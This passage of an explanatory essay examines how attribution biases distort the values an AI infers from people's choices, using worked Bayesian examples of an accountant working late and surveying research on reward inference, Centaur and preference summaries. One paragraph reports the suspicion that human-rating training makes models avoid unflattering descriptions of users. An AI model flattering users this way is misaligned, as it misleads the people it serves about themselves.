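| Five that reflect various traits | 29.3% | 67.5% |
| Five that reflect the relevant trait | 63.0% | 82.5% |
| Five that reflect the relevant trait, plus mismatched ones | 61.8% | 72.9% |

A few well-chosen preferences can predict a choice in an unrelated area. The trait was most useful for organising the evidence. On the researchers' own questions, labelling the five preferences with the correct trait raised accuracy to 76.0%, but giving the label without the preferences lowered it to 37.8%.

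The benefit is probably smaller for real users. The researchers used a model to generate questions and preferences around particular traits, so these imaginary users are more consistent than most people. The best results also require someone to know which trait matters. Without labels, accuracy was 43.0% with a search program trained to find suitable preferences, compared with 30.3% with an ordinary search.

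Working out the trait from preferences was harder still. Gemma 3 4B was right 54.5% of the time. It recognised high levels of every trait but at most 40% of low levels, such as the low openness of someone who prefers routine. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models less likely to give users descriptions that sound unflattering. If so, summaries by such models would make people seem more adventurous and sociable than they are.

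The experiments also start from preferences that reflect a trait. A request made under pressure may not reflect one, and an assistant that saw five requests from the same exam week would infer a lasting preference that the student holds only until her exams end. A summary such as "wants quick meals during exams" is nearly as short as "prefers quick meals", and it would still let the assistant suggest a slower meal for the anniversary.

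## How would these biases distort the values an AI infers?

An assistant that fails to account for a student's exams recommends the wrong dinner. Similar errors could do more harm in a system that infers what people value in general and acts on its conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal values, so the system needs normative assumptions from elsewhere. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong proposes assuming that people's models of each other's preferences and rationality are informative about the real ones.

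Armstrong again relies on how much people agree in their judgements of each other, and adds that they mostly agree with other people's judgements of them too. Drunk people, for example, generally accept that drink makes them worse at carrying out long-term plans. He attributes this agreement to humans using the same mental machinery to assess each other, and tending to reuse the machinery they use to assess themselves. He concedes that the agreement is imperfect and varies between cultures, individuals and even within one person.

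But shared mental processes would lead people to agree even where these processes are wrong, just as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders agreed with the participants' mistaken explanations. A system that relied on these processes would copy the errors.

### Where each bias enters

An observer who applies this assumption with Bayes' rule has to combine three judgements:

P(values | act, reason, situation) ∝ P(values) × P(act | values, situation) × P(reason | values, act, situation)

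Each bias distorts at least one of the terms on the right, which concern the person's values, the act and the stated reason. The table applies the biases to an accountant who often works late.

| Bias | Term it distorts | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence bias | The act: the observer neglects the situation | Staying late on orders looks like devotion to the job |
| Actor-observer asymmetry, where it occurs | The act: the observer allows for the situation only in his own case | He blames the demand for his own late evenings and ambition for hers |
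| Naive realism | The act: the observer assumes that she believes what he believes | She wrongly fears dismissal, and he concludes that she likes staying |
| Motive-attribution asymmetry | The values: the observer expects worse motives from a rival group | He suspects her of wanting to outdo her colleagues |
| Overestimating rationality | The act: the observer treats habits as considered choices | An evening she stayed out of habit counts as a preference |
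| Rationalization | The reason: the observer assumes that it caused the act | He accepts a reason that she made up afterwards |

These judgements can also enter a formal model unnoticed. Armstrong points out that researchers often adjust a model until the simulated person seems human, for example by assuming that people are nearly rational only when they have few options. He doesn't object to this, but he wants researchers to admit that they are projecting their own view of human rationality.

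### Eighteen late evenings

Suppose that the accountant works late on 18 of 20 evenings, and that her employer demands it. An observer wants to know whether she puts her career or her family first, and considers the two equally likely at the start. Under this demand, a career-first accountant would stay late with probability 0.95 on any evening, and a family-first one with probability 0.85. These numbers are invented. The odds that her career comes first are then

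(0.95 ÷ 0.85)^18 × (0.05 ÷ 0.15)^2 ≈ 7.4 × 0.11 ≈ 0.82

or a probability of about 45%. Each late evening is weak evidence for career, because almost anyone would have stayed. Each early departure is stronger evidence for family, because leaving meant defying the employer. The 20 evenings nearly cancel out, and the observer should remain undecided.

Now take an observer with correspondence bias, who ignores the demand. He uses probabilities that would be right for someone free to leave, say 0.8 for a career-first accountant and 0.3 for a family-first one:

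(0.8 ÷ 0.3)^18 × (0.2 ÷ 0.7)^2 ≈ 3.8 million

He has seen the same 20 evenings and made no arithmetic mistakes, but he is now almost certain that her career comes first.

More data makes the biased observer more confident that she puts her career first. If she stays late on 36 of 40 evenings, his odds rise to about 14 trillion to one, while the informed observer's probability falls to 40%. Suppose she does put her family first, and therefore stays late on 85% of evenings in the long run. The informed observer will eventually discover this, but the biased observer will become ever more confident of the opposite, because 85% is much closer to the 80% he expects of a career-first accountant than to the 30% he expects of a family-first one. His predictions will also be fairly accurate, so checking them would give him little reason to doubt his model.

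Observers between these extremes do much better:

| What the observer assumes about the demand | Odds that career comes first | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It exists, and he knows its effect | 0.82 | 45% |
| It exists, but a family-first accountant would obey it 80% of the time, not 85% | 1.4 | 58% |
| There is a 10% chance that it exists | 6.2 | 86% |
| There is a 1% chance that it exists | 60 | 98% |
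| It doesn't exist | 3.8 million | over 99.99% |

Allowing even a 1% chance that someone demanded the late evenings reduces the odds from millions to one down to 60 to one, because a demand would explain those evenings so much better than a family-first accountant's free choice. An AI system that can't learn people's circumstances could therefore avoid the worst overconfidence by allowing for circumstances it doesn't know about.

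These calculations assume that the evenings are independent of one another, given her priority and whether there is a demand. But a single deadline might keep her at work for a whole week. If each working week were one decision, 20 evenings would amount to only four observations, and four late weeks would give the biased observer odds of about 51 to one. The calculations also assume that the demand is not evidence about her values, although career-first people may be more likely to take demanding jobs.

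### "I do it for my family"

The accountant explains her late evenings by saying, "I do it for my family." Suppose a family-first accountant would say this with probability 0.8. The observer also needs the probability that a career-first accountant would falsely say the same. The observer then updates the odds that she is career-first by multiplying them by the second probability and dividing by the first.

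| Chance that a career-first accountant says it | Career first, informed observer | Career first, observer who ignores the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | over 99.99% |
| 0.4 | 29% | over 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 5% | over 99.99% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

An informed observer's conclusion about a person's values depends almost entirely on how often stated reasons are false, which can't be determined from that person's behaviour or words. A model can't easily learn this rate from text either, since people seldom record that the reason they gave was false. The evidence on self-reports suggests only that the rate is well above zero for some kinds of act.

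In the last row, the observer trusts her completely and assumes nobody ever says this falsely, so her one sentence outweighs any number of evenings, including those when she was free to leave. A system that trusted everyone this way would infer the values people claim rather than those they act on, and people tend to claim values their group approves of. Models that readily credit a whistleblower with wanting to help others may already lean this way.

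By contrast, the observer who ignores the demand has to conclude that the accountant is lying or deceiving herself, unless he thinks a false statement is practically impossible. His correspondence bias therefore makes him cynical about her reasons, even if he wasn't particularly distrustful of what people say to begin with.

Cynicism can also be the original mistake. Suppose career-first accountants actually say this with probability 0.2, so an informed observer should lower the probability that she is career-first from 45% to 17%. A cynic who thinks everyone says such things equally often will stay at 45%, rejecting a true reason along with the false ones. If he thinks career-first accountants say it more often (0.9 against 0.5, for instance), he will count her statement against her and move to 60%, and she can't correct him in either case by explaining herself again.

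Observers may also trust some people more than others. An observer who uses 0.05 for members of his own party and 0.8 for its opponents will put the probability of career-first at 5% for an ally and 45% for an opponent, even though both worked the same evenings and gave the same reason.

There is a further difficulty, because the accountant may mean that the overtime pays for her children's education. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value many things only for the sake of something else, and that a record of how much they value each thing leaves this out. He calculates the value of an outcome o as

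V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is its value in itself, and each impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some other outcome x. Suppose that a late evening is worth −1 to the accountant in itself, but raises her chance of keeping a job worth 100 to her family from 90% to 95%. Its total value is −1 + 5 = 4, so she stays. An observer who attaches the whole 4 to the work itself would expect her to stay even if her job were secure. De Font-Reaulx gives the similar example of a woman who gets a flu vaccination, from which an algorithm might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

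### How far can a wrong model of people mislead?

The accountant's case is an example of misspecification, meaning that the observer's model of how people behave is wrong. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes three common sources: misjudging what a person could have done, what they knew, and what they were planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. If someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something on day 100, an observer who overlooks the plan may conclude that they enjoy boredom, since that correctly predicts their behavior on 99 of the 100 days.

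They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed rational choice with random errors assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it, the model attributed her whole record to random error, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A model that allowed for a tendency to overvalue the present never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

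The ignored demand most resembles a mistake studied in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021). In the paper's example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because he didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that thinks he considered both concludes that he likes flashy packaging and paying more. In simulations on small grids, such mistakes often did no harm, and some even helped. The worst results came when the robot assumed the person had a better option than any he really had, and also overlooked some of his real options. A simulated person who chose the less bad of two routes through lava then seemed to seek out lava, because every alternative the robot considered was better. Likewise, an observer may assume that the accountant could leave at five without penalty, and forget that her real alternative was to leave at five and risk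 her job.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out exactly which errors one popular model can tolerate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, has unlimited data, and watches someone who takes every possible action at least occasionally. The observer can be sure of inferring a reward function with the same best policies as the true one if and only if, in every situation s, the person's most probable actions are exactly the best ones:

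argmax over a of π(a | s) = argmax over a of Q*(s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q*(s, a) is the total reward they can expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible. Random mistakes, however common, are therefore harmless in this sense as long as the best action remains the most frequent. The guarantee fails for someone like Alice, who usually puts off work she ought to start. Skalse and Abate also proved that nearly every natural model loses the guarantee if the observer is wrong about what actions lead to, for example if he doesn't know that leaving early could get the accountant fired.

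In this result, an inferred reward function is either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the size of the error and concluded that a very mild misspecification can cause a very large error.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too found that a tiny error in the model of a person can be disastrous, but only when they constructed a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the observed actions. They proved that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the difference between the person's real and assumed behaviour. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity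 and crash, and the inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model came closer to how they really played.

Skalse and Abate object that the proof requires a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and a technical condition that may not hold in typical cases. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, since two reward functions can be far apart on that measure and still rank every policy the same way. The accountant example fits both views. Misjudging a family-first accountant's obedience by five percentage points moved the answer only from 45% to 58%. But ignoring the demand means expecting her to stay late 30% of the time when the true figure is 85%, and a guarantee about small errors is of little use for an error that large.

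### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

A system could try to learn people's biases along with their values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid, some of whom were short-sighted or overconfident. The researchers inferred each simulated person's reward function and measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by following it.

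| How the system modelled people | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the biases, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned the biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the biases with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning how people plan helped, but only with an assumption that people are nearly rational or with outside knowledge of what they wanted in some tasks. The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Learning also introduced error, because the neural network imitated people's planning imprecisely. For a simulated person who chose perfectly, an exact planning model recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned models recovered about 87%.

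A known bias can even help an AI infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, includes an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever they want, so their path reveals nothing about their preferences. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so their path shows which reward they value more.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a remedy for bias in the human ratings used for training. A language model estimates how likely each rating is to be biased, and the system adjusts how rational it assumes the rater was. This improved the results even when the model detected bias imperfectly. But if the language model has correspondence bias itself, it may miss cases in which circumstances produced the rating.

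Watching for longer doesn't necessarily help either. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider people who choose repeatedly between options that succeed or fail, and who always misperceive some of the results. If someone notices every success but remembers half of the failures as successes, an option that works 40% of the time seems to work 70% of the time. They choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the option really did work 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell which is the case.

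Biechy and colleagues proved that intervening can reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount an option's failures more strongly the more they already trust it. The observer makes the option fail repeatedly and sees whether the person gives it up. For the accountant, a kinder intervention would be to suspend the demand. If she then left early three evenings in a row, the informed observer's probability that her career comes first would fall from 45% to about 2%.

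### Is it a mistake to believe what people say?

So far, a stated reason has counted only as evidence of what someone would choose, but many people would object that it matters in its own right. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while choices reflect constraints and trade-offs. Arguably, an assistant should serve a person's ideals. If Alice usually procrastinates but says she wants to finish her paper early, an assistant that goes by her past choices would help her procrastinate.

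The argument for inferring values from choices is that choosing means giving something up. The accountant can say that her family comes first without giving up a single evening, and a system that rewarded such statements would serve eloquent people best. Economists therefore infer "revealed preferences" from what people choose. But this approach doesn't justify ignoring the demand that she stay late. Her choice shows that she would rather stay late than risk her job, which is compatible with putting her family first.

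Choices also depend on beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they think it is harmless, and leaves the question open. The AI would help if it respected the person's choice, but not if it followed what they would want knowing the facts. Neither more data nor a better model of behaviour would settle which it should do.

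In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the idea that preferences capture values. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. The accountant may never have ranked her career against her family, in which case the 45% answers a badly posed question. Asking her might not help, since people sometimes form a preference only when asked for one (*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, 2025). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate standards for what a good assistant does, and that the assistant follow those standards instead of maximising anyone's inferred preferences.

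This would make a wrong inference about the accountant's ranking less dangerous, but attribution biases would still matter. A good assistant has to understand people's reasons, and the same biases can lead it to misread them.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "I do it for my family" as a single claim, when it is about both why she stayed late and what she cares about. She could be wrong about why she stayed, perhaps because she stayed when she saw her colleagues staying, and still be sincere about her family. In that case, someone predicting when she will work late should mostly discount what she said, but an assistant helping her decide whether to ask for shorter hours should take it seriously.

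## Can data on what people choose correct a model's account of their motives?

An explanation of why the accountant works late also implies something about what she will do next. If her employer stops demanding late hours, she should leave earlier if the demand was her only reason for staying, but not if she stays because she loves the work. One could therefore have a model propose a reason for a choice, derive a prediction from that reason, and reward the model when people's real choices match the prediction. This might weaken some of the errors that models learn from text, because explanations that predict badly would receive less reward.

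### Rewarding explanations that predict

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried this on choices13k, the gambling data on which untrained models had overestimated people's rationality. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. In one problem, option A pays $27 for certain, and option B pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10%. About 71% of people chose B. Training repeated four steps:

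1. The model reads a problem and writes 12 answers. Each gives reasons and then forecasts what share of people will choose each option.
2. A program rewards each forecast with 1 − |predicted share for B − actual share for B|. In the example, a forecast of 50% earns 0.79 and a forecast of 70% earns 0.99. Shares that don't add up to 100% earn nothing.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the 12 answers from each answer's reward.
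4. Training makes the above-average answers more likely, including their reasons, and the below-average ones less likely.

There is also a small bonus for the right format, but nobody checks whether the reasons are true.

For comparison, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen to output the human percentages without giving reasons. One used ordinary fine-tuning. The other used the method behind Centaur, a larger model of human choice, which counts only errors in the human figures. The table shows typical errors (the square root of the published mean squared error) on 1,462 problems they had kept out of training. For the last four rows, they gave one model's reasoning to another model, which then made the forecast.

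| Model making the forecast | Reasoning it used | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Its own | 26 |
| Rewarded for forecasts | Its own | 12 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 12 |
| Centaur's method | None | 12 |
| Untrained | From the rewarded model | 15 |
| Rewarded for forecasts | From the untrained model | 26 |
| Untrained | From the ordinary fine-tuned model | 28 |
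| Untrained | From the model trained by Centaur's method | 27 |

Choice data clearly corrected the forecasts, and giving reasons neither helped nor hurt accuracy. The swaps suggest that the reasoning affects the forecast. But Zhu and colleagues removed only the formal forecast at the end of each text, and the reasoning before it often worked towards a final prediction. The remaining text may therefore have revealed the answer as well as the reasons for it.

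GPT-4.1 labelled the causes in the rewarded model's reasoning. Expected value and risk aversion were the most common, each appearing in roughly a third of the separate thoughts, followed by loss aversion and a preference for certainty. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of behaviour.

They also had 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, compare explanations from before and after training, with the forecasts removed. The volunteers preferred the later explanation 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1's ratings of the answers rose slightly at first, levelled off, and dipped towards the end. Both the volunteers' preferences and GPT-4.1's ratings measure only how reasonable an explanation seems to a reader.

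The method also depends on what the model already knows. Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, rarely compared expected values in its reasoning, and its typical error was 23 points when rewarded for forecasts but 13 after either kind of fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues doubt that the method could produce a new theory. A model trained only on text from before Kahneman and Tversky's work on risk probably wouldn't discover their theory this way. Causes that people rarely write about, such as an object's position on a table, may be equally hard for a model to find.

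### Predicting choices without reasons

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on about 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each training text describes one participant's session, choice by choice. The researchers tested Centaur on participants it had not seen. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' specialised models (geometric means, calculated from the published scores). Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama in new kinds of experiment, including one on logical reasoning.

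Centaur predicts people's choices without explaining them, but Binz and colleagues used its predictions to improve another model's explanation. They used an experiment in which people saw four experts' verdicts on two products and picked the better one. Given the choices, DeepSeek-R1 generated the explanation that people count the favourable verdicts and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this rule into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer favourable verdicts because a more reliable expert liked it.

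Suppose that, of four experts, only the best likes product A and only the two worst like product B. Counting the experts who like each product gives A 1 point and B 2. Weighting the experts by reliability, at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, gives A 1 point and B 0.375. The researchers replaced DeepSeek's rule with a weighted average of the two scores. With equal weights, A scores 1 and B about 1.19, so the choice is close. The revision reduced misfit, measured with a penalty for extra parameters, from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

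This procedure tests an explanation more strictly than Zhu's does because the forecast follows from the formula. A model that writes out its reasons can still make a forecast that doesn't follow from them. But the formula describes only how people combine experts' opinions, not why they want a good product.

Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy reflects an understanding of people. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model can predict each next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches only once, after the better machine becomes the worse one. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly, but a player who followed it would never switch.

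Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a game of this kind, using choices generated by a simple learning formula. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did, but when the models played by themselves, Llama behaved more like the formula. Centaur adapted only weakly after the machines swapped, and in some runs it never switched. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration and winnings in the same game, so whether Centaur seems human-like depends partly on which statistics one compares.

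Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur's fundamental limitation is understanding instructions. In one test, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they added the instruction "Please choose option A" to the questions. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that Centaur keeps much of its accuracy when the prompt contains little more than a person's earlier choices.

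Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this suspicion on smaller models they had trained on the same data. They removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained (1 means all of it, 0 means none). Without the instructions, 0.84 remained. The figure fell to −0.12 when they also replaced what participants saw and the results of their choices with vague placeholders, and to −0.26 when they left little but the earlier choices. So these models did use the content of the experiments. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 trained models beat the best untrained one, which suggests that corrections learned from choice data may not carry over to unfamiliar choices.

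Even so, Oh and Gobet don't regard such models as explanations. They recommend using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, so theorists can see how much their own theories miss. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and could be fitted to data from any source, whereas a theory of the mind must rule out some behaviour.

### Letting people edit the explanation

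In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) moved beyond gambling to films and moral dilemmas. A language model sees pairs of options and lists five reasons for choosing each option. It then condenses the reasons into ten features, such as humour or emotional depth, and compares the options on each feature. A person's own choices determine how much weight each feature gets.

Take two films that the model placed at opposite ends of emotional depth, *The Color Purple* and the parody *Meet the Spartans*. Reasons for the first might include emotional storytelling and period detail, and a reason for the second might be irreverent humour. Suppose *The Color Purple* scores 2 points higher on emotional depth, 2 lower on humour and 1 higher on historical authenticity. (These numbers and the weights below are invented.) The probability that a viewer chooses it is

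P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(2 × depth weight − 2 × humour weight + 1 × history weight))

If she chooses it, the system might show her these statements: "You love emotional depth", "You prefer to skip humor intensity" and "You like historical authenticity". Perhaps she enjoys comedies but not parodies, so she changes "prefer to skip" to "like" in the second statement.

| | Depth weight | Humour weight | History weight | Chooses *The Color Purple* | Chooses the funnier of two equally moving films |
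|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before her edit | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 88% | 31% |
| After her edit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73% | 60% |

The last column assumes that the second pair differs only in humour, by 2 points. Both sets of weights correctly predict her first choice, but they would lead to different recommendations.

The system doesn't simply accept her edit. It picks the weights that minimise

misfit to her choices + (λ/2) × size of the weights² + (μ/2) × distance from her statements²

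where λ discourages extreme weights and μ sets how much her statements count. If μ is 0, the system ignores them. The researchers chose μ by checking which value best predicted other participants' choices, so choice data can help settle how far to trust what people say about themselves, at least for prediction.

About 900 people each made 20 choices. Some only made choices, some could also keep or remove each statement, and some could also change it on a five-level scale. The table shows by how many percentage points each addition raised accuracy on choices the system had not used. It also shows, on a six-point scale, how strongly people preferred the summary of their tastes that included their edits, with positive numbers favouring that summary.

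| Addition | Accuracy, dilemmas | Preference, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named features instead of random ones | +8.1 | not tested | +6.8 | not tested |
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Five-level scale | +2.3 | +0.64 | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The model's list of reasons was useful, and edits usually helped. But people clearly preferred the edited film summaries even where accuracy did not improve. The accuracy figures also use settings the researchers chose afterwards. With the settings that produced the summaries people read, edits raised accuracy on films by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, which could be chance. People may like a summary that repeats their own corrections whether or not it describes their motives.

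The system is also biased in the reasons it looks for, because its prompt asks for tastes that would apply to many different films. The resulting statements, like many assistants' notes on their users, leave out circumstances. A father who picks a cartoon because his son is in the room might be told "You love family-friendly content". He can remove the statement, but he can't change it to "only when my son is here".

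The tests also measured opinions more than conduct. Participants said which film they would rather watch and which action in a dilemma was more ethical or understandable, but they didn't have to watch the film or act on the judgement.

### Two explanations, one set of choices

A model can forecast people's choices accurately and still explain them wrongly, as a control experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows. They replaced people's choices with invented ones that depended only on how many outcomes each option had. If A had one possible outcome and B had two, two-thirds of the imaginary people chose A, whatever the amounts. The average reward rose towards 0.97, so the forecasts missed by only about 3 points. Dislike of complexity was the only real cause of the choices, but it rose from about 16th to just 6th among the causes mentioned in the model's reasoning.

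The prompt still presented the task as explaining human choices, which probably encouraged familiar explanations. GPT-4.1 may also have split mentions of complexity among several labels. Even so, the result weakens the argument that because the model mentions expected value and risk aversion most, they must matter most in people.

The same two causes can be impossible to tell apart in a real person. Suppose a woman repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed $40 and a gamble that pays $80 or nothing with equal probability. She takes the guaranteed money 70% of the time. One explanation is that she dislikes risk. Another is that she dislikes complicated options, and the gamble has two outcomes to think about. In either case,

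P(guaranteed money) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

where x is the strength of the dislike. An x of 0.85 gives 70% under both explanations, so a model would earn the full reward for either.

The explanations imply different values, though. If she dislikes risk, a financial adviser should keep her savings somewhere safe. If she dislikes complexity, she might be happy with a riskier investment once someone explained it simply, and the safe account could cost her money. Ten thousand more choices between the same two options wouldn't show which explanation is right.

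### Data that could separate them

The most direct test is to change the circumstances in a way that makes the explanations predict different results. The woman could choose between an option that pays $39, $40 or $41 with equal probability and the old gamble of $80 or nothing. The first option is more complicated but carries almost no risk. If she dislikes risk, she should usually take the first option, and if she dislikes complexity, she should usually take the gamble. Raising every payment by a dollar would probably do very little to distinguish the explanations.

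Response times are less reliable. Binz and colleagues predicted nearly four million of them from how evenly Centaur's probabilities were spread over the options, since people take longer over close decisions. That method can't separate the two explanations, because both give 70% and therefore the same predicted time. Times would help if the explanations also described how she decides. For example, she should choose the guaranteed money faster if she avoids complexity by not reading the gamble than if she weighs the risk. But a quick choice could also mean that she made up her mind about risk long ago.

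If she learns that the gamble she turned down would have paid $80, she may regret her choice under either explanation, which would do little to distinguish them. Her regret would be more informative if it came after someone explained the gamble clearly but before anyone knew the result. Even then, she would be reporting on her own mind, and such reports can be unreliable, because people sometimes justify choices they never made.

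Later reversals are easy to overinterpret. Someone who takes the guaranteed money 70% of the time will make different choices on two occasions 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, even if nothing about her has changed. Reversals are better evidence when they follow a known change. Suppose a clear explanation removes her dislike of complexity, so that she should take the gamble half the time, but leaves a dislike of risk untouched, so that she should still take it 30% of the time. If she then takes it in 20 of 40 choices, the odds shift towards complexity by a factor of

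(0.5 ÷ 0.3)^20 × (0.5 ÷ 0.7)^20 ≈ 33

With 5 out of 10, the factor would be only 2.4.

Higher accuracy on the original choices can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both already predict those choices equally well. Asking readers which explanation sounds better doesn't help either, since their answers mostly show which theory they hold.

Even an experiment that decisively showed she avoids complicated options would leave open whether she values simplicity for its own sake or is making a mistake that she would want help with. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that an adviser would need a normative assumption to choose between these readings, for example that her choices after a clear explanation reflect her values better than her choices before it.

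### What choice records leave out

Choice data are also distorted. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that choices reflect habits, impulses and constraints as well as preferences. A shopper who buys the same coffee every week may have last compared brands years ago, so 300 purchases could reflect a single decision. If the shop stocks only two brands, the purchases show at most which of the two the shopper prefers. Training a model to predict these purchases does not reward it for mentioning the habit or the limited stock, because "loves this brand" predicts them just as well until the shop changes its stock.

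The large research collections have different gaps. Choices13k gives only group percentages, and a group can split 70 to 30 because everyone is a little cautious or because most members are very cautious and the rest aren't. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's data come mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations and leave out details such as age and income. Oh and Gobet add that no participant in the collection appears in more than one experiment, so the data can't show whether someone who avoids risk in a gambling task also avoids it at work or only when gambling.
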